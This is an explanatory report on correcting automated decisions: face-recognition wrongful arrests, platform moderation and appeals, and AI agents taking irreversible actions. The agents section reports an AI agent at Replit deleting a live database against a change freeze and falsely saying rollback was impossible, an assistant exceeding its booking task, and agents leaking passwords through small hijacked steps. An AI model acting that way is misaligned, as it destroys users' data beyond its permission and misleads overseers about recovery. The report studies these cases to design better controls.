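Most of these police forces had rules that should have prevented an arrest based on a match. Osorio's complaint cites a Florence policy that treats face recognition only as a source of leads. A written order in Jacksonville Beach described results as "strictly investigative leads". British forces are supposed to treat matches as intelligence. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest.

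Such a rule doesn't specify what evidence investigators need beyond a match. The Jacksonville Beach order required officers to make their own "identity determination", and the ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a lineup met that requirement. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap by forbidding arrests based only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the suspect's face, such as a payment, a phone's location or a vehicle. Lipps's bank records were such evidence, and her lawyer found them before the police did.

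A rule also needs someone to enforce it before the arrest, but each agency can assume that another will. Fargo's chief accepted that his officers had overlooked steps, but noted that the case "still went to the state's attorney's office and was reviewed" (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). Jacksonville Beach police said the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the state attorney. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face database, said its training was clear and liability lay solely with the officer (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). The sheriff whose sergeant sent the "93% match" said that if anyone offered a face match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office.

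Each of these officials may be describing their own rules accurately, but the prosecutor and the judge depend on what the investigator chooses to give them, so several layers of approval can all rest on one person's judgement. Fargo now plans to have a supervisor or unit commander ask for further steps before a case goes to prosecutors. That will help if the supervisor sees the original image and the evidence against the match as well as the investigator's summary.

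The policies may still prevent many wrongful arrests. When an investigator follows the rule and drops a wrong candidate, the case doesn't lead to a lawsuit or a news report.

### Damage that lasts after release

Discovering the mistake may not end the harm quickly. Fargo's police chief said that police could have resolved Lipps's case sooner if the local jail had told them she was there, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). A notification system at that jail could have shortened only the last 55 days or so of her detention, because she had already spent 108 days in Tennessee.

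Dillon had to borrow $1,500 and pledge the title to his truck to leave jail the day after his arrest. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges, 59 days after the arrest, he had paid a lawyer several thousand dollars and missed about a month's work during the crab season. It took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record. His police photograph stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and copies remained on other sites. In another case from Jacksonville, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that a wrongly arrested man lost $45,000 and was under a court order that separated him from his daughter. A police report on him remained even though a judge had ordered its removal.

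These effects differ in how fully and quickly someone can undo or compensate for them. A record can in principle be corrected, but copies of it make this difficult. Money can replace lost wages, but it compensates poorly for 163 days in jail.

A wrongful arrest can make another one more likely. The photograph from Choudhury's first wrongful arrest led police to him in 2026. They then took a new photograph, and he now fears further matches. He also sometimes needs security clearance for government work, and has to explain both arrests when clients ask.

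### Confrontation and the effect on bystanders

Live use has dangers that retrospective use doesn't, because a passer-by has no warning and a confrontation can begin within seconds. Thompson's stop nearly led to his arrest because he would not give fingerprints. Retrospective use can also lead to a frightening confrontation, as it did for Lipps, but the police have time to make enquiries and plan the arrest first.

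A live error can also end in an arrest. Big Brother Watch's *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* (2026) summarises a Daily Mail report about Rennea Nelson, a midwife who was six months pregnant. A live system in a B&M shop in Essex wrongly flagged her as a shoplifter, and she was then wrongfully arrested. The summary gives no details of what checks the shop or the police made. If the report is right, a live match led to a harm more often associated with retrospective ones, and it began with a private company's alert rather than a police watchlist.

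Live scanning also affects people who never trigger an alert. When Liberty Investigates reported on Choudhury's case, Thames Valley Police's cameras had captured about 100,000 faces and led to six arrests, or one arrest for roughly every 17,000 faces. London's system blurs the images of people who do not match and deletes their biometric data. This limits what the police can do with the data later, but each person has still gone through an identity check they did not choose.

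Some people may avoid a place or a protest to escape that check. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, joined Thompson's case and argued that cameras at demonstrations could have this "chilling effect". The High Court accepted that live face recognition can engage the rights to free expression and assembly, especially at protests, but noted that the police policy requires officers to consider this risk before each deployment. It also ruled that much of Carlo's evidence was opinion. The case therefore does not show how many people stay away, which would be hard to measure because police statistics do not count them.

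Retrospective searches involve bystanders as well. Each search can compare one face with millions of others, and Florida's database includes driving licence photographs of people the police have never arrested. Those people do not know when a search includes them, so it is less likely than a live camera to change where they go. But people might stay away from a march if they expected police to search footage of it afterwards, just as they might if the cameras were live.

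### What the known cases can and cannot show

Comparing Thompson and Choudhury is fairly useful because both were in England and neither was charged. Choudhury lost about 20 times as many hours as Thompson. The BBC reported that none of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest. If all ten people had lost 30 minutes, they would have lost five hours in total, about half of what Choudhury lost. Lipps's time in jail equalled more than 7,800 half-hour stops.

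The number of hours someone is held does not measure fear, humiliation or the effect on everyone else the cameras scanned. Lipps's case also depended on US rules about warrants, jail and transfers between states, so it would be wrong to attribute all 163 days to retrospective face recognition. A witness's mistake could have led to the same warrant, but the match explains why police in North Dakota suspected a woman in Tennessee.

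The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results, with detentions ranging from hours to months. These cases are not a random sample, because they become public when somebody discovers the software's role and then finds a lawyer or reporter. That can take years. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. The Dillon complaint does not name Osorio's case or the 2023 arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, which the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* includes.

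A person who spends months in jail is more likely to sue than one who is stopped for ten minutes in the street, so public cases probably overstate the typical harm of a wrong match. They also undercount wrong matches, because some suspects never learn that software suggested their name. Nobody knows how far these two distortions offset each other.

There is therefore no reliable rate of wrongful arrests per retrospective search. Dividing the few known cases by the number of searches would give only a minimum. Faces and alerts are counted better for live use, but those figures cover police deployments, not shops. The cases do show that a slower process can do far more harm to one person. Whether retrospective use also does more harm in total depends on how many wrong matches lead to police action. Police could start to find out by recording, for every arrest, whether face recognition first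 produced the suspect's name.

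## Moderating posts before, during and after publication

A social media platform can check a post before anyone sees it, while people are sharing it or after somebody complains. It can restore a post it removed by mistake, though perhaps too late for the post to be useful. Once other people have saved copies of a harmful video, the platform cannot recall it.

### From upload to appeal

| Stage | What takes effect at once | Who can correct a mistake |
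|---|---|---|
| Matching uploads against known material | The platform blocks the upload | The platform, if the uploader appeals or staff find a wrong entry on the list |
| Classifier decision at posting | Software publishes the post, removes it or sends it to a reviewer | The author can appeal against a removal; other users can report a post left up |
| Reduced distribution | The post stays up, but fewer people see it | A reviewer, or the author if they know about the limit |
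| Live-stream monitoring | The broadcast continues unless software or staff cut it off | Viewers who report it, and reviewers |
| User report | Usually nothing until the platform has reviewed it | The person who reported the post can appeal if the platform leaves it up |
| Removal or suspension | The post or account disappears | The platform, on appeal; in the EU, an outside body can recommend a different decision |

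Matching relies on a hash, a short digital fingerprint of an image or video. Platforms use hashes that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a file, so the software can still recognise it. A person has normally judged the original already, and the software only has to check whether the upload matches it. However, if staff add a harmless picture to the list of blocked files, the software will block every copy of it, possibly on several platforms if companies share their lists.

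To screen new material, a platform needs a classifier, which estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform may remove posts that score above a high threshold, publish those that score below a low one and send the rest to reviewers.

Software makes many of these decisions alone. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision to the user and submit the explanation to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recently listed 3.8 billion decisions over 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. The 367 platforms in the database include online shops, so many of the decisions concern products rather than speech.

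### The Christchurch live stream

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, disputes the timing and says he reported the stream while it was live, according to Business Insider.

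Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. By then it had about 4,000 views, more than 95% of them after the broadcast had ended. Before anyone alerted Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, so removing the original could no longer stop the video from spreading.

In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. An earlier statement, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), combined the two as "about 1.5 million videos" removed. The distinction matters because nobody on Facebook saw the blocked copies, while the other 300,000 were available for some time. Of the copies that Facebook found, matching therefore stopped about 80% before they could do any harm there. That percentage excludes the copies that Facebook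 missed, and neither statement gives the number of views that the 300,000 received.

The copies arrived at an average of 17 a second, too fast for people to check each one. Many were hard to match to the original because people had filmed television screens, recorded their own monitors or edited the video to evade detection. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began to match the soundtrack, which often stayed the same when the picture changed, and shared the versions it had found with other companies.

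Moderation during the livestream failed for other reasons. Facebook's classifiers had too few examples of this kind of video to learn from. Rosen also worried that software sensitive enough to catch it would flag thousands of harmless video game streams, and reviewers might then miss a real attack. Facebook prioritized reports of live videos, but it prioritized reports of videos that had just ended only if they mentioned suicide. The first report of the Christchurch video came after the stream ended and gave a different reason, so Facebook did not prioritize it.

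Facebook decided not to delay live streams the way some television stations do. There were millions of broadcasts a day, and a delay would also have postponed viewers' reports and any call to the emergency services. This is a good argument against delaying every stream, because a delay helps only if somebody checks the stream before it goes out. It is weaker for the small group of streams that a classifier flags as suspicious, since a platform could have people watch those. However, the Christchurch video would not have been in that group, because it did not trigger the classifiers.

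If the stream had been cut off after five minutes, fewer people could have saved it, and they would have had less footage to save, but someone might still have saved a copy. The formula for how harm builds up before a fault is stopped works poorly here because copies kept spreading after Facebook had dealt with the original stream.

Blocking the copies also restricted legitimate speech. Some people shared the video to condemn the attack, and news organisations broadcast parts of it. Facebook banned all of these uses, so its software did not have to determine why someone had posted a clip.

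### How many removals do appeals reverse?

Under the DSA, users can complain to the platform about a moderation decision and then take the dispute to an independent body or a court. In the first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

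The share of complaints that led to a reversal has since been higher. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, or 39.1%. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

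People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so none of these percentages is the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions that eight social platforms submitted to the EU database in the same half-year. On Maynard's figures, the four platforms with the most complaints handled about 38 million complaints and reversed about 13 million decisions, which is about 35% of the complaints but only 2% of the 630 million decisions.

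The 2% figure is very rough. Some complaints come from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post, and many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal. Some platforms also submit their decisions late. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was about 31 days.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets a better estimate by checking a sample of its removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrong removals at about one in ten of all removals, or less than 0.1% of all content. The second figure is far smaller because it is a share of all content rather than of removals, just as London's false alert rate is lower per face than per alert.

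### Disputes outside the platform

Very few people go beyond the platform's own complaints process. Users submitted 14,989 disputes about the largest platforms to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

Many decisions against platforms were probably made by default, which may be partly why platforms appear to be wrong nearly every time. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the centre, one of the out-of-court bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing the content.

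| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| All decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Removed posts, after seeing the content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up, after seeing the content | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts, after seeing the content | fewer than 150 | 35% |

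The 59% figure is more useful, but it covers only cases that somebody disputed and for which the platform supplied the content. Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes about posts left up, so those disputes are not typical of what users report.

A decision took 65 days on average. A photographer in Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture the following March. The photograph may have been worth just as much three months later. But if a platform removes an announcement of a Saturday protest on Thursday, restoring it on Monday is too late to reach people who might have attended.

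The same delay hurts people who want a post removed. In March 2026, a non-profit submitted hundreds of disputes over racist comments about footballers after a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Appeals Centre Europe found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments were still on Instagram.

Decisions by DSA dispute settlement bodies are not binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 64.9% of cases at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, platforms ended up handling the content as the body had recommended. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok but about 13% for Meta's platforms, so a user who wins a case against Meta over a removed post is unlikely to see it restored. Two of the researchers work at User Rights.

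### Wrongful suspensions of accounts and groups

Suspending an account removes years of posts and contacts and stops the person from publishing new posts. In June 2025, Meta admitted that it had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups because of a "technical error". BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that one of them, a group for memes about bugs, had more than 680,000 members. Meta restored it. The administrator of another group, with 3.5 million members, wrote that it had been gone for a few hours.

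Meta denied that there was a wider problem with personal accounts. By August, more than 500 people had contacted the BBC about bans, many after accusations of breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases:

- A dress shop owner in Eindhoven lost an account with more than 5,000 followers in April. Meta reinstated it in August, after the BBC asked about it.
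- A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days.
- Instagram banned a former London teacher in May over child exploitation rules. The BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the ban in June. Instagram restored the account in July with an apology, then banned him again.

Restoring an account cannot make up for weeks of fear that the police will call about a false accusation. The teacher's case also shows that a person who later reviews a ban can repeat the software's mistake. But these cases do not show how many bans were wrong. A petition against wrongful bans had more than 36,000 signatures, but that is not a count of confirmed errors. Independent review has not settled the question either, because Appeals Centre Europe received the content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

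Besides the error with groups, Meta has admitted that a bug more than doubled its wrong removals for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025 (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

### Meta's move towards user reports

In January 2025, Meta decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations, such as bullying. Its software would focus on illegal content and severe violations, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta's main reason was the number of mistakes. In December 2024, it removed millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It also wanted to allow more speech, and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

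Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. By the next quarter they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first figure.

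A platform that removes fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer even if its judgement is no better, as Social Media Today pointed out. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Research by Digitalt Ansvar, cited in a document from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025.

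Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a fairer test because removing fewer posts does not by itself improve it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The earlier estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so Meta's judgement seems to have improved. But if the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 9%, that alone would reduce mistakes by only 40%. Much of the 75% fall in mistakes probably came from removing fewer posts, though the precision figures are global and the 75% covers only the United States. Meta also cautions that the people who label the samples make mistakes, and that the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

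Meta tracks the opposite error by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating posts. Prevalence changed little in most categories; the main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared such posts; work to reduce mistakes |
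| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the table cannot show how much of the rise came from the new policy. Meta did attribute an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the increase. Later changes in labelling make comparisons over long periods unreliable. Meta planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026.

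Low prevalence can hide serious harm to individuals. If 30 classmates see a post bullying a teenager, those views add almost nothing to a percentage based on billions of views. A post that Meta's looser rules now permit does not count as a violation, however much it upsets its target.

Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who worked on online harassment, was more worried about this change than about the end of Meta's fact-checking programme. If Meta waits for a report, somebody has to see the post first, and that person is often its target. Meta made an exception for teenagers and still hides bullying and some other harmful content from them without waiting for a report.

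Relying on reports also requires a reporting system that works. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and challenging its decisions do not comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested several large platforms. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, told the Commission that the platforms removed only 57% of the illegal content HateAid reported, even after it had used every available remedy. When HateAid complained about a platform's refusal to act, its success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

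### Free speech and checks before publication

Lawyers call a ban imposed before publication a prior restraint. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, thought a free press should not need permission to publish, although the law could punish it afterwards. The principle limits governments, and a private platform may set its own rules, but the reasons behind it still apply to a company that controls much of what people read.

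If a platform removes a post after publication, readers who saw it can argue about whether the removal was right. When software blocks a post at upload, only the author knows, so a mistaken rule can last much longer. The author also has to persuade the platform before the post can be published, and may give up if the subject will be out of date by the time a reviewer answers. FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's decision to restrict automated flagging to the most severe violations.

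Victims have good reason to object to review after publication, because it leaves them to bear the harm of every mistake. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review the threats quickly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, concluded that the delay exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". Threats can also drive people out of public debate, so leaving them up harms free speech too.

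The case for checking posts before publication is strongest when a person has already judged the material and any further viewing does serious harm, as with copies of the Christchurch video or of child sexual abuse material. It is much weaker when a classifier has to interpret a new joke or a heated argument about immigration, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong and the platform can remove most such posts later with little added harm. Meta's division of violations by severity roughly follows this reasoning, but it treats bullying as less severe even though the target may see the post within minutes.

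### Slowing a post's spread

A platform that is unsure about a post can publish it but limit how many people see it until a reviewer has checked it. It might show the post to the author's followers but keep it out of recommendations and search results. The followers can still read the post, and fewer people see it if it turns out to be harmful.

Suppose a platform cuts the reach of doubtful posts by 90% while they await review. If such a post would normally get 10,000 views an hour and review takes three hours, it gets 3,000 views before the review instead of 30,000. Now suppose that 30 of every 100 doubtful posts break the rules. Per 100 posts, the limit prevents 810,000 views of harmful posts and delays or loses 1.89 million views of legitimate ones. The limit is worth having if preventing one view of a harmful post matters at least 2.3 times as much as keeping one view of a legitimate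 post. That seems reasonable for a threat of violence, but not for mild swearing.

The platform can reduce the harm by promoting a post again once a reviewer has cleared it. This would work for a recipe but not for a warning about a road closure that afternoon.

Slowing a video's distribution does little to stop copying, because a determined user needs to see it only once to save it. The Christchurch stream had fewer than 200 live viewers, and people could reach it through a link on 8chan without Facebook recommending it.

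Authors may also not realise that a platform has limited their posts, a practice often called shadow banning, so they can't appeal. The DSA gives users in the EU a right to challenge such limits, and Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about them in March 2026. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end most of the limits it imposed only because its software predicted that a post might break a rule.

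A temporary limit can also become permanent in practice if the platform has too few reviewers. It could make each limit expire after six hours unless a reviewer renewed it, but it would then release harmful posts whenever the queue was long.

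## AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

For each post, a moderation system decides whether to publish, limit or remove it. An AI agent can take dozens of different actions in one session, some easy to undo and some impossible to undo. An agent that tidies a project's files may also email a customer about them, and a mistake in the email is much harder to correct than a misplaced file.

### How a model's output becomes an action

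A language model only produces text, so another program has to turn that text into actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this surrounding software the harness. It controls which tools the model can use and what the agent may touch, and it keeps the records. A session runs in a loop:

1. The model receives the user's goal and a record of what has happened so far, and plans the next step.
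2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as send a message.
3. The harness runs the call, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The tool reads or changes something outside the agent, such as a file, a database or somebody's inbox.
5. The harness adds the result to the record, and the model plans again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

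A bad plan does no harm before step 4, so prior review has to happen at step 3 or earlier. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". Errors can spread at step 5, because an agent that misreads one result will base its next action on the mistake.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a training day from Tuesday to Thursday.

| Action | Effect outside the agent | How far someone can undo it |
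|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and the list of 40 participants | None | Nothing to undo |
| Draft an email | None until someone sends it | Delete the draft |
| Change the date in a shared calendar | Colleagues may see the new date | Change it back, unless someone has already acted on it |
| Cancel Tuesday's room | Other people can book the room | Book it again, if it is still free |
| Pay a deposit for Thursday's room | Money leaves the account | Ask for a refund, perhaps less a fee |
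| Send the email | 40 people rearrange their week | Send a correction |

The draft needs less control than the payment, so calling the whole agent "live" would be misleading. A manager approved the plan, but nobody checked the email before it went to 40 people, so "reviewed" would be misleading too.

Most agent actions are easier to undo than sending an email. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If irreversible calls were spread randomly across sessions, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one, but they probably cluster in sessions where the task is to send or publish something. The 0.8% estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

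### How long agents work between human checks

Anthropic measures the length of a turn, which runs from when its coding agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Two other datasets give similar figures for the longest 0.1%. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, reports 55 minutes, and *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports more than an hour.

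Total running time is much longer for people who use several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running nonstop. Someone who spent an eight-hour workday only checking that output would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users, but more than 10% of all Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week.

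These figures will soon be out of date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

An agent can delete a database in much less than 45 seconds, so even a short turn can be unsafe. The number of irreversible actions since the last check is a better guide to risk than the number of minutes.

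Experienced users tend to watch an agent work instead of approving each action beforehand. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching works well for code, because a programmer can restore the previous version, but not for email, because the user can interrupt only after the message has gone.

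Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones.

### Five reversibility classes

An organisation that wants to control actions individually needs a way to sort them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, numbered R0 to R4.

| Class | Test | Example | Suggested rule |
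|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can put back exactly what was there | Saving a new version of a project in Git, a program that keeps a project's history | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action produces an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table, which someone can later delete | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
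| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the list of changes that a programmer had picked for the next saved version | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Overwriting a database record without keeping the old value | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R1 has three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions can meet the first condition but not the other two.

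The class therefore depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Overwriting a private record can move from R4 to R1 if the organisation first saves the old value and confirms that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the action goes back to R4. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because the people who read the information will still know it. The harness treats any tool it does not recognise as R4 unless a trusted source has labelled it as safer.

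An action's reversibility is separate from its severity. Cancelling a $2 million order for a fixed 10% fee is compensable but costs $200,000, while a spelling mistake in a sent email is irreversible but does almost no harm. A company that decided which actions need approval only by their reversibility class could use up its reviewers' time on the emails.

### The review of 150 tools

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools that agents can connect to. They then reviewed 150 of the tools, taking a similar number from most classes.

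| Draft class | Tools reviewed | Same class | Higher | Lower | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | 75 | 67 | 6 | 2 |

About half of the 148 rated tools kept their draft class, and most of the others received a higher one. That share would probably be higher across all 536 tools, because 62% of them are in R0, where agreement was high. If each class matched at the same rate as in the review, about 74% of all the tools would keep their draft class.

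The result for R1 is more worrying because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking, and only one of its 31 tools kept that classification. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A company has to settle those questions for its own systems before it lets an agent act freely.

The review is weak evidence about which classes are right. Sufi, one of the two authors, was the only reviewer. Sufi rated nine tools individually, then approved the other 139 ratings in batches from an AI system's proposals. Automation bias could easily have affected those approvals. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI rated a browser tool as having no effect, although the tool could write its output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, and they recommend a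 further study in which several people rate the tools independently.

### Undoing a command without undoing its consequence

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action worked. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the file from a snapshot (a saved copy of an earlier state) removed the agent's edit but erased the colleague's work. A merge, which compared the versions, reversed only the agent's edit. If both had edited the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

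A database test had a similar result. After an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check that compared "before" with "after" would have found nothing wrong. In a third test, a colleague saved a new version of a project after the agent had saved one. The standard undo command removed the most recent version in the project's history, which was the colleague's, and left the agent's in place.

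These tests show that an undo command can succeed and still destroy data. They used small, artificial files and databases, so they don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary work.

Undoing other people's reactions is harder than restoring files. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Even if it could have put the name back an hour later, the customer might already have missed a free place. The user had asked only for a booking, and the other customer had no part in the session.

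### The Replit database deletion, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

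The agent's replies to Lemkin incorrectly stated that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation had already described rollbacks as covering database changes.

Accounts agree that the records were restored but differ on who restored them. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered them manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin may have lost other work, since a Replit rollback discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

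The deletion was much easier to reverse than it first appeared. The loss could still have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the false reply and stopped looking for a copy. An agent's statement about whether it can undo an action is model output and may be wrong, so people should test the recovery themselves, preferably before they need it.

Replit afterwards began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separation is probably the most useful of these changes because, unlike Lemkin's freeze, it does not rely on the agent following an instruction.

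### Harmless steps that combine

An agent can also do serious harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. If a company lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, the agent can issue 40 refunds of $49, a total of $1,960, without triggering a check. Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, gives the example of an agent that leaks passwords through routine steps, first reading the file that contains them and then sending data out in 25 small requests.

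An earlier step can also change how reversible a later one is. Suppose an agent deletes old backups to save space and then overwrites a customer list. Someone who approves the overwrite because they think the list is backed up will be wrong, since the agent has just deleted the backup.

Bahidika suggests keeping running totals of an agent's changes, outside contacts and uses of sensitive files, and asking for approval when a total passes a limit or the sequence of actions matches a known pattern. Bahidika did not test the idea, but Waghmare and Sufi tested a narrower version. Once an agent has read any data, their rule treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this and two simpler rules to recordings of earlier agent tests, some of which included attempts to hijack the agent.

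| When the software asks for approval | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 normal sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| By class, taking earlier reading into account | 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule caught 11 more harmful actions than the second and added only nine requests. It caught all 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data, whereas an ordinary rule would count the visit as reading. The 29 actions came only from successful attacks that the researchers could trace to one action. An action counts as caught if the software would have asked someone to approve it, and that person might still have said yes.

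### What oversight would 177 incidents have needed?

Bahidika sorted 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, into four levels of oversight.

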